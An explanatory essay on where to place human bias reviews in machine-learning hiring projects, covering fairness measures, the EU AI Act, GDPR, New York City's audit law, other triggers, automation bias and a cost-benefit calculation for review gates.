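# Human review for bias in machine-learning projects: where to place it, what should trigger it, and what it costs in speed

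## The stages of a machine-learning project and the places where people can check it

In a human review for bias, people examine a machine-learning model, its data or its decisions for unfair treatment of groups such as women or ethnic minorities. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. Banks use these models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to support diagnosis, and employers use them to sort job applicants. If the past examples reflect discrimination, the model can reproduce it. One model may handle every application a company receives, so its faults can harm far more people than a single prejudiced clerk could.

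Organisations respond by adding checkpoints to their projects, where a person must review something before work continues or while it is under way. A checkpoint that blocks the next step until someone gives approval is called a gate. Checkpoints take time, and a badly placed one may find nothing. The best places for them depend on how bias gets into a model, which differs from stage to stage.

Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants. The company receives 2,000 applications for one kind of job, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from women. The model scores each application, and recruiters invite the highest-scoring applicants to an interview.

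### From the choice of target to retraining

The company first has to choose what to predict. It wants good employees, but no database records who they are, so the team picks a substitute, such as whom the company hired in the past, what rating a manager gave after a year, or who stayed for two years. Past hiring decisions reflect the preferences of recruiters, and ratings reflect those of managers. Length of stay counts against people who left because colleagues treated them badly. A reviewer at this stage can only examine the plan and talk to people, because there is nothing to measure yet. The textbook chapter *Fairness* suggests asking, among other things, which groups the system could harm, how the data came about, and where the people concerned disagree about what is fair. It also recommends showing those people mock-ups, since even a diverse team will not foresee every problem. Its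 example is an application form whose figurative language autistic customers might find hard to follow. The company can still change everything at this point, including whether to build a model at all.

Next the team collects records and labels each one with the answer the model should learn to predict. Suppose it uses the company's last 1,000 hires, of whom 850 were men. The model then has only 150 examples of how women's applications relate to later success. The labels may also be unfair if the managers who gave the ratings were unfair. Hiring data also can't show how the applicants the company turned away would have performed. A reviewer can count the records for each group, read the labelling instructions, and have two people label the same files to see where they differ. The team can then collect more data or rewrite the instructions. *Fairness* describes data collection as often the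 stage where effort does the most to make a model fairer.

To build the model, a team chooses its features, the pieces of information that go into the score, and fits it to the data. Teams usually delete sex because it is a protected attribute, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on it. Deleting it does little by itself, because other features can act as proxies, which reveal a protected attribute or social class indirectly. For example, cheerleading, the sailing team or classical music on a CV can reveal an applicant's sex or social class. An outside auditor without access to the code can change only the sex on an application and see whether the score changes. If the score changes for even one application, that proves the model uses sex. If no scores change, the auditor has learned little, because the test left the proxies unchanged.

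Reviewers can look more directly for features that act as proxies for sensitive attributes. The online guide *Bias Detection throughout the Pipeline* recommends producing a report for a person to read after each step of data processing. The report should show missing values, imbalances and the correlation between each feature and the sensitive attributes. Some features are less informative for one group than for another. American-style recommendation letters, for example, are less informative about applicants from countries where referees express praise differently. At this stage, the team can still drop or adjust features, or give some training examples more weight.

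Testing produces the first results, which let reviewers compare groups numerically for the first time. If the test data come from the same files as the training data, both share the same bias, and a model that repeats the preferences of past managers will look accurate. An overall average can also hide a gap between groups. If 85% of the people in the test data are men, a model that is right about 90% of the men and 60% of the women is still 85.5% accurate overall. A reviewer who finds such a gap can send the team back for more data or ask for a different cut-off score. Setting a separate cut-off for each sex is technically easy, and *Fairness* notes that it can be seen as a form of affirmative action. US law has forbidden it for employment tests since 1991, so reviewers of those tests need another remedy.

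At release, recruiters start using the model on real applicants. A model fitted to head-office jobs may do badly when a subsidiary uses it for warehouse work. Results also depend on choices outside the model, such as how many people go on the list, whether recruiters see a score or only a rank, and whether a low score means automatic rejection. Release is a natural place for a gate because a reviewer can examine the whole arrangement before it harms any applicant. The company can still limit the model to certain jobs or require a person to confirm each rejection. Changing the target is harder by this stage, since it means new labels, new training and new tests.

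Once the model is in use, reviewers can examine real selection rates and real files. They also have to watch for drift, a change over time in the data or in the model's performance, which may begin when the company starts advertising somewhere new. A recruiter can correct a single decision, and the company can change the cut-off or stop using the model. But if the correction comes months later, applicants the model wrongly rejected may well have found other work.

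The next stage is retraining on newer data, which in this case describe people whom the old model shortlisted. This creates a feedback loop, because a woman who wrongly got a low score was never hired and so has no performance rating to contradict the rejection. *Fairness*, whose running example is mortgage lending, suggests discarding past automatic refusals from the training data and keeping those that a person reviewed. A reviewer can also compare the old and new versions' results on the same applications. Companies can easily miss this checkpoint, because a scheduled program can retrain a model overnight with nobody present.

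### Reviewing the system and reviewing the case

In a system review, a person examines a model, its data or its overall results. In a case review, a person examines the model's output about one applicant before it takes effect. Only system review is possible before release, because there are no cases yet. After release, a company can do both, and some laws require a person to oversee model-based decisions about applicants.

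Checking totals and checking individual files catch different faults. Suppose 20% of the men and 15% of the women reach the shortlist. A recruiter reading one rejected woman's file cannot see that gap, but may notice that the software misread her last job title, which the totals would not show. The choice of files also limits which mistakes recruiters can correct. If the shortlist has 200 men and 150 women, 1,650 applications lie outside it. Recruiters who read only the 350 shortlisted applications can remove people but cannot add anyone the model wrongly left out.

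Reviewing every decision is often impractical, so people may review a sample afterwards instead. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, points out that any harm has already happened by then and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. Sampling is therefore a form of system review. It can show that the model treats older applicants badly, but it does not protect the individual applicant. A company can also have the model pass doubtful cases to a person, which is known as deferral. EDPS warns against assuming that systems do this automatically; designers have to build it in.

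A gate stops the work while people deliberate, whereas an alert lets the model keep scoring applications until someone acts. An alert is an automatic message that a measure has crossed a set threshold, for instance that women's selection rate this month fell below four-fifths of men's. *Bias Detection throughout the Pipeline* recommends such alerts as part of continuous monitoring. They cause no delay, but they can protect people only after the threshold is crossed, and only if a named person has the authority to intervene.

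Three stock phrases describe where the person stands in relation to a running system:

- With a human *in* the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. A recruiter confirms every rejection.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Rejections go out automatically, and a supervisor can halt them.
- With a human *over* the loop, a person or committee decides whether and under what rules the system runs, and looks at its results as a whole.

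Usage varies, and some writers call the last arrangement "human in command". The phrases also leave out a lot, including how much time the reviewer has. A recruiter with ten seconds for each file is "in the loop" just as much as one with ten minutes.

### Which measure of fairness applies

A reviewer who compares groups needs to know what should be equal. The simplest option is the selection rate, the share of each group that reaches the shortlist. Dividing one group's rate by the other's gives the selection-rate ratio. If 15% of women and 20% of men reach the shortlist, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

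A ratio of 0.75 is too low by a common rule of thumb in the United States. The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines on how employers select staff, which are applied by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination. Enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The ratio is a warning sign and does not settle the matter. With 20 men and 20 women, a shortlist of four men and three women also gives 0.75, but one more woman would close the gap, and the guidelines allow for such small numbers. A gap that passes the rule can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Among 10,000 men and 10,000 women, selection rates of 20% and 17% pass at 0.85, yet chance would hardly ever produce such a difference.

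The rule's official standing is now in doubt. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations and calls the guidelines unlawful. The statute behind them is unchanged, and National Law Review stresses that applicants can still sue over a selection procedure that has a disparate impact, meaning one that disadvantages a group without being necessary for the job. A ratio below 0.8 is still a sensible reason to examine a procedure more closely.

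A reviewer might check whether the model selects people from each group at the same rate, which the literature calls group fairness or demographic parity, or whether it makes mistakes equally often for each group. In the table below, 200 of the 1,000 men and 100 of the 1,000 women are suitable for the job. The middle column shows the women's results with one cut-off score for everybody, and the last column shows their results with a lower cut-off for women.

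| | Men | Women, same cut-off | Women, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 120 | 60 | 74 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 80 | 90 | 126 |
| **Selection rate** | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| **Suitable applicants missed** | 40% | 40% | 26% |
| **Unsuitable applicants shortlisted** | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| **Share of the shortlist that is suitable** | 60% | 40% | 37% |

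With one cut-off, the model misses 40% of suitable applicants and lets through 10% of unsuitable ones, regardless of sex. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, which requires both error rates to be the same across groups, and equal opportunity, a weaker requirement that applies only to the rate at which suitable people are missed. However, it fails the four-fifths rule. The lower cut-off equalizes the selection rates but makes the error rates differ between the sexes.

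A better model would not avoid this. Let *b* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of its suitable members whom the model shortlists, and *f* the share of its unsuitable members whom it shortlists. The group's selection rate is then *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), or *f* + (*t* − *f*)*b*. If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the two selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *b*, here 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The gap disappears only if both groups contain the same share of suitable people or if *t* equals *f*, which would mean the model selects no better than chance.

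The bottom row of the table is another candidate, and it was central to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Fairness*, the news organisation ProPublica objected that the error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the manufacturer answered that a high-risk label was equally likely to be wrong for either group. In the shortlisting example, the model with one cut-off passes ProPublica's test but fails the manufacturer's, because 60% of the men on the list are suitable, compared with 40% of the women.

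Each measure also misses something. Calculating error rates requires knowing who is suitable, and in practice that information comes from the labels. If managers underrated women, the figure of 100 suitable women is too low, and a model can reproduce the managers' prejudice and still show equal error rates. Selection rates need no labels, so a company can calculate them on the day the list comes out, whereas it may never learn which of the people it rejected would have done well. But selection rates don't measure accuracy. If a company took the 200 best-scoring men and drew 200 women at random, the rates would match, but the draw would find only about 20 of the 100 suitable women.

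A reviewer who isn't told which measure to apply can therefore pass or fail the same model. *Fairness* treats the choice of measure as a political decision that the organisation should make deliberately and justify. The organisation should make it when the team chooses the target, before anyone knows which measure the model would pass.

### How reviewers themselves can go wrong

Human reviewers make errors of their own. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one should not. EDPS, which names recruitment among the fields at risk, explains that a system's output frames the options before the person has begun to think, and that people defer to expertise they believe the system has. They may also fear the consequences of overriding the model's recommendation if it turns out to have been right. If a recruiter approves each rejection because the score is low, the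 decision is in effect still automatic, and the review only delays it.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. A recruiter who has seen the model recommend one hopeless candidate may ignore its list from then on and rely on personal impressions, which can be less fair than the model. The same person can show both tendencies. *Fairness* describes police officers who used a model's predictions as grounds for an investigation when these fitted their own prejudices and disregarded them otherwise. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether case review works. Reviewers may agree with the model often because it is good or because they aren't reading the files, and their overrides can add bias as well as remove it.

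Sources disagree about which stage deserves the most attention. *Fairness* says that intervening at data collection has the most effect, while EDPS thinks oversight of the running system may matter most, because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. Both positions are plausible in theory, but choosing between them requires evidence on whether a check at a given stage reduces unfair outcomes and how much delay it causes.

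## What triggers a review under current laws and company procedures

Legislators and companies have already written rules without that evidence. These rules contain triggers, which are stated conditions that make a review compulsory. A trigger may be the field in which an organisation uses a model, the effect of a decision on a person, a score on a questionnaire, a use that a company regards as sensitive, a measured gap between groups, or a change to the model. Some rules also sort systems into risk tiers, which determine how much review each system gets.

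### The field of use: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex lists uses in education, credit scoring and recruitment, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

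The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the company in the shortlisting example buys its model, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. Before release, the provider has to examine the training data for likely biases, document the system and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems the provider carries out this assessment itself, so the Act requires a check before release but doesn't require an outside reviewer.

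Article 14 deals with human oversight while the system is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor how it runs
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
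- stop it safely

These design requirements oblige the vendor to make case review possible, but for recruitment they don't specify how many files a person must read or how long each should take. The Article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

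Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces this central duty. A junior recruiter without the authority to reverse a rejection would not qualify.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first use, the deployer must record whom the system will affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that shortlists job applicants with a model would have to write one. An ordinary private employer would be exempt but would usually still need a data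 protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires one when significant decisions are based on systematic automated evaluation of people.

None of these three articles applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and regulated products. According to its preamble, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment for Article 27 and asks the Commission's AI Office to provide a questionnaire to simplify the task.

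Many systems already in use will stay outside the Act for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system before December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged 2026 model into the 2030s without Article 14 ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

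Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act also gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. A shortlist with a selection-rate ratio of 0.75 does not automatically breach it. The 2026 amendment makes such gaps easier to find by allowing deployers, as well as providers of high-risk systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The new article states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

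### The effect on a person: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies in any field, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits them. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. This review happens after the decision, and only for people who ask for it.

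A recruiter who confirms every low score after ten seconds might not stop a rejection from counting as based "solely" on automated processing under the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The court treated the score itself as an automated decision where the loan depended decisively on it, even though a bank employee formally made the final choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be taking automated decisions under the GDPR.

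Article 22 of the GDPR is difficult to enforce because outsiders can rarely prove whether a person actually made a decision. It is also poorly suited to finding bias against groups, because it leads only to reviews of individual cases.

### Questionnaires and sensitive uses

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how much review an automated system needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to complete this questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, at the start of design and again before release. The questions cover the project, the data, the kind of decision and how easily its effects can be reversed. The total score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale. Outside experts must examine systems at Level II and above. At Levels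 III and IV, a person must also make the final decision in every case.

The questionnaire also has questions about what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If the answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from its impact score. A project at 55% then drops from Level III to Level II, where the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision. Planned precautions can therefore remove the requirement for a person to review each case before anyone knows whether the precautions work.

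This method has the advantage of starting early and scaling the review to the stakes. Its weakness is that the project team answers the questions. A team that has not thought of career breaks as a source of bias will not report them as a risk, so the score will be too low. Departments must publish the completed assessment, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

Microsoft uses a shorter test. In its Responsible AI Standard, the company asks teams to assess an AI system's impact early in development and requires them to report any "sensitive use" to its Office of Responsible AI. A use is sensitive if the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A model that shortlists job applicants, for example, affects life opportunities. Specialists outside the project examine the reported use and can set conditions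 that the team must meet before release.

According to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, employees had made more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Employees evidently use the procedure, and they use it more as the company builds more AI. The totals don't show how many products the reviewers changed or stopped, how long they took, or how many sensitive uses nobody reported. Because specialists judge each case, they can notice dangers that a questionnaire wouldn't ask about, but each case takes up their time. Meta, by contrast, has automated much of its product risk review.

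### Measured disparities: New York City and LinkedIn

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Local Law 144 forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

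The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The ratios cover sex, ethnicity and combinations of the two, so Black women, for instance, appear separately. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

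For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The resulting ratio can differ greatly from the ratio in the actual selection. Suppose 520 of the 1,000 men and 480 of the 1,000 women in the shortlisting example score above the median. The ratio is 480 / 520 = 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But the company invites only the top 350 applicants, and the ratio of women's to men's invitation rates is 0.75.

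The law requires employers to measure and publish a disparity, but it sets no ratio that permits use of the tool, requires employers to stop using it, or triggers any other step. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the example gives no further step. The trigger for review is the use of a tool plus the passing of a year, whatever the ratio. Any corrective effect depends on employers, applicants or lawyers reacting to the published figures.

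Newer state laws have not adopted the audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that forbids employers to use AI with a discriminatory effect, bars the use of postcodes as a proxy for protected groups and requires notice to employees. In June, the state postponed the detailed rules on notice. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notice when a tool's output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. Connecticut's law does not require an audit, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Such laws give employers a reason to test for bias but do not specify when a person has to review the results.

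LinkedIn has used measures of disparity in product development. It runs A/B tests, in which some users get a new version of a feature and others keep the old one. Teams normally compare averages, which can rise even when most users are worse off. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), by Guillaume Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn, describes how the company also compares how unequally the two versions spread their benefits. They used the Atkinson index, an economists' measure that is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 as a few people get nearly everything.

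For a moderate aversion to inequality, the index is 1 − *m*² / *x̄*, where *x̄* is the average benefit and *m* is the average of the square roots of the individual benefits. Suppose four members each receive four messages from recruiters under the old version, so the average is 4, *m* is 2 and the index is 0. Under the new version, they receive 1, 1, 9 and 9. The average rises to 5, which would look like a success, but *m* is still 2, so the index rises to 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Analysts can then examine why two members lost most of their messages.

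LinkedIn applied the method to thousands of experiments. Because software calculates the index, people need to look only at the experiments that stand out. The method needs no data on sex or ethnicity, so companies that don't hold such data can still use it, but the index cannot show who is losing. The two members with one message each might be women, newcomers or people in small towns. A model that was already unfair before the test, and is equally unfair in both versions, also doesn't stand out.

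### Changes to the model: bank rules

Banks have long had rules for reviewing a model again after a change. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. They asked banks to have people who had not built a model validate it before use, to monitor its performance and to review it at least once a year. Banks were to validate a model again after a material change, such as retraining, and might also need to do so after drift, when a change in customers or markets made the model unreliable.

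Applied to hiring, a rule of this kind would prevent an overnight program from replacing a model with nobody present. The company would first have to define a material change, since sending every small update to a validator would stop routine work. It would also have to add fairness measures to the validation, because the bank guidance was about losses from bad models, and US law deals with discrimination in lending separately. A validator who checks only accuracy could approve a retrained model that selects fewer women than the old one. A change trigger also does nothing about unfairness that stays constant from one version to the next.

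### The triggers applied to the shortlist

The table uses the shortlist with a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. Each row assumes the company is an organization that the rule's author has authority over, such as an EU employer, a Canadian department or a bank.

| Rule | Does the model trigger a review? | Stage and kind of review | What the review can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (field of use) | Yes, from December 2027 for new or significantly changed systems | The provider reviews the system before release; trained staff oversee it in use | The Act sets no limit for the ratio |
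| GDPR, Article 22 (effect on a person) | Yes, if low scores lead to rejection without real human judgement | A person reconsiders a case after the decision, on request | The gap between men and women; applicants who don't ask |
| Canada (questionnaire score) | Yes; the answers fix the level | Experts review the system before release from Level II; a person decides each case from Level III | Risks the team did not think of |
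| Microsoft (sensitive use) | Yes, because jobs are life opportunities | Specialists review the system before release | Uses nobody reports |
| New York City (annual audit) | Yes, if the score outweighs every other criterion | An independent auditor reviews the results before use and every year | Nobody has to act on 0.75 |
| LinkedIn (measured inequality) | Only if an A/B test shows that a new version spreads benefits less equally | Analysts review the results during testing | Which group loses; bias common to both versions |
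| Bank guidance (change) | Yes, at first use, after material retraining and yearly | Independent validators review the system | Bias, if they test only accuracy |

Only New York's rule would routinely produce the 0.75 figure, and even its audit might report 0.92 for a scoring tool. None of the rules would require the company to choose a different target because of the ratio. Canada's questionnaire and Microsoft's impact assessment come early enough that changing the target would take little work, but the team has no selection rates to examine at that stage.

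### What is known about compliance

The best evidence so far of how organisations respond to a law requiring them to review a hiring model comes from New York City. Student researchers spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city's jurisdiction, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice to applicants, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of *Null Compliance* (2024).

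An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, or may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its software. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight is therefore exempt, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. As a result, the small number of published audits doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law.

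Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Their search took hundreds of hours and produced 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. Published audits are probably not a fair sample of hiring tools, because an employer with bad results has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

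Missing data made even the published ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could shift a group's result. If *s* of the group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Suppose 200 more people had applied to the company without stating their sex, and all were women. If none reached the shortlist, the women's rate would be 150 / 1,200 = 12.5% and the ratio 0.63, but if all did, the ratio would be 1.46.

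In the extreme case where all the missing applicants belong to one group, which the researchers concede is unlikely, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Under either assumption, an employer cannot safely treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a pass.

The auditors' methods also varied. The rules allow artificial test data when an employer has too few real results, and 16% of the reports used such data. One audit generated applicants' scores at random, so its ratios did not measure the tool's effect. Others pooled data from several employers, as the law permits, but readers could not tell how much came from the employer named on the report. The researchers found 2024 audits to follow only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the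 tool.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings for the law's first two years. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The officials had not used their own workbook for these checks or asked the city's technology office for help. The city also relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

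Cunningham and Witt note that very few real complaints arrived. This is unsurprising, because a rejected applicant who received no notice has no way of knowing that a model was involved. Later years may differ, since the agency has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Still, the early record indicates that a trigger needs someone to look for the organisations that ignore it.

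The AI Act contains a similar weakness. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task or checks work that a person has already completed. No authority approves this decision in advance. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption doesn't account for automation bias, through which software meant only to support a human judgement can still steer it.

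The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a model that scores applicants from their CVs is unlikely to qualify. Providers who exempt themselves must also document their reasoning, give it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. But the 2026 amendment shortened the database entry and no longer requires a summary of the provider's grounds, so outsiders can find out that a provider has claimed the exemption more easily than they can find out why.

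### Whether oversight rules protect people

Even full compliance would help little if the reviewers can't do what the rules expect of them. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. He argues that people are generally poor at the oversight these policies require, partly because of automation bias. An experiment by European Commission researchers also casts doubt on reviewers' ability to do this.

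Green's other objection is that oversight can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. A government agency that wants to use a questionable model can answer critics by promising that a human will make the final decision, which makes the model acceptable to the public even if the human changes nothing. When harm follows, the caseworker who approved the decision gets the blame, although the agency chose the model and the vendor built it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it before adoption. This would move the compulsory gate to the start of the project, and the case reviewer would no longer be the main safeguard.

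Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and that people may trust a system more than their own judgement. The final Act still refers to automation bias in Article 14, apparently the first mention of a cognitive bias in an EU legal provision, but leaves out the Parliament's fuller explanation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act obliges providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Authorities will find this duty hard to enforce, and a vendor might do no more than put a warning in the manual. Deployers control many causes of the bias, such as workload and time pressure, yet their duty in Article 26 doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, and that providers must take measures that work because Article 14 demands effective oversight.

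Suppose a rejected applicant claims that a recruiter blindly followed the score. One decision can hardly prove this, because an attentive recruiter might have rejected the same person. Psychologists demonstrate automation bias over many decisions under controlled conditions, and testing the company's procedure that way would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the most practical way to prove such a claim. An expert could examine the training material and the system's logs, where time stamps might show that the recruiter approved 200 rejections in ten minutes.

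The expert would still need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of a shortlist with three of ten women and four of ten men, again a ratio of 0.75. A vendor that has promised a ratio of at least 0.8 would have to call this unfair, but the employer might look at the seven people and find nothing wrong. EU discrimination law has so far relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, and the vendor's threshold doesn't bind the overseer. If the parties cannot agree that the outcome was wrong, they will struggle to show that automation bias caused it.

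Defenders of oversight reply that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give others, including explaining decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected and having someone to hold responsible. A recruiter who seldom improves on the model could still explain a rejection and answer for it. The three scholars add that lawmakers need to state which of these roles a person should fill, because each requires different training and powers. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption, for instance by making overseers justify their decisions.

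The reply is persuasive only where the overseer has real authority and leaves a record that others can check. Otherwise, as Green complains, the recruiter takes the blame for a choice the company made. The AI Act partly addresses this complaint by requiring that overseers have authority and support, and by requiring oversight in addition to its rules on data and accuracy. The complaint applies more strongly to rules that remove a safeguard when a human is involved. In New York, for example, an employer can avoid the yearly audit by telling recruiters to give the score no more weight than the CV, and an applicant has no practical way to find out whether they do.

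## Calculating when a review is worth its delay

The laws and company procedures described above make reviews compulsory without comparing the harm a review prevents with the time it takes. Simple arithmetic allows that comparison. Suppose the company has built its shortlisting model and could place a gate before release. Six quantities matter:

- *p*, the chance that the model has a serious bias fault
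- *d*, the chance that the review finds the fault and the team fixes it
- *H*, the harm that the fix avoids
- *C*, the cost of staff time
- *D*, the days of delay
- *v*, the cost of one day's delay

On average, the review pays if *p* × *d* × *H* > *C* + *D* × *v*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *d* is 50%, *H* is $2,000,000, *C* is $10,000, *D* is 10 and *v* is $3,000. The review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $50,000 of harm and costs $10,000 + 10 × $3,000 = $40,000, so it is worth doing. But it leads to a fix in only one project out of 40. The company spends $40,000 on each of the other 39 with no visible return, so managers may well think the review is useless.

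The gate is worth its delay by only a thin margin. It stops being worthwhile if *p* falls below 4%, *d* falls below 40%, *H* falls below 1.6 million, or the delay exceeds 13 days. The result therefore depends partly on whose harm the company counts, since *H* will be smaller if it includes only the company's own legal costs than if it also includes the wages lost by people the company wrongly rejected. If the new model is fairer than the recruiters it replaces, each day of delay also harms applicants, and *v* should include that harm.

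Some reviews cause no delay because they run alongside other work. If *D* is zero, the review in the example costs 10,000 and is worth its cost when *p* exceeds 1%.

The formula omits the cost of the repair, which depends heavily on the project stage. Including that cost, *R*, reduces the benefit to *p* × *d* × (*H* − *R*). If changing the target just before release costs more than 400,000, the review costs more than it saves. At the planning stage, the repair might cost 20,000 and the review might delay work by only three days. The reviewer then needs to catch only about one fault in five to justify the delay, which matters because there are no results to measure yet.

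A second review of the same quality is worth less than the first. Once a model has passed one review, the chance that it has a fault drops from 5% to about 2.6%. A second independent review would prevent about 26,000 of harm and still cost 40,000.

### False alarms

Reviewers also stop some models that have no serious problems. If *f* is the chance that this happens to a sound model, and *F* is the cost of one false alarm, the review's total cost rises by (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*. Suppose each false alarm leads to another round of staff time and delay, so that *F* is 40,000. With *f* at 10%, the extra cost is 0.95 × 0.1 × 40,000 = 3,800. The review is worth doing unless *f* exceeds about 26%.

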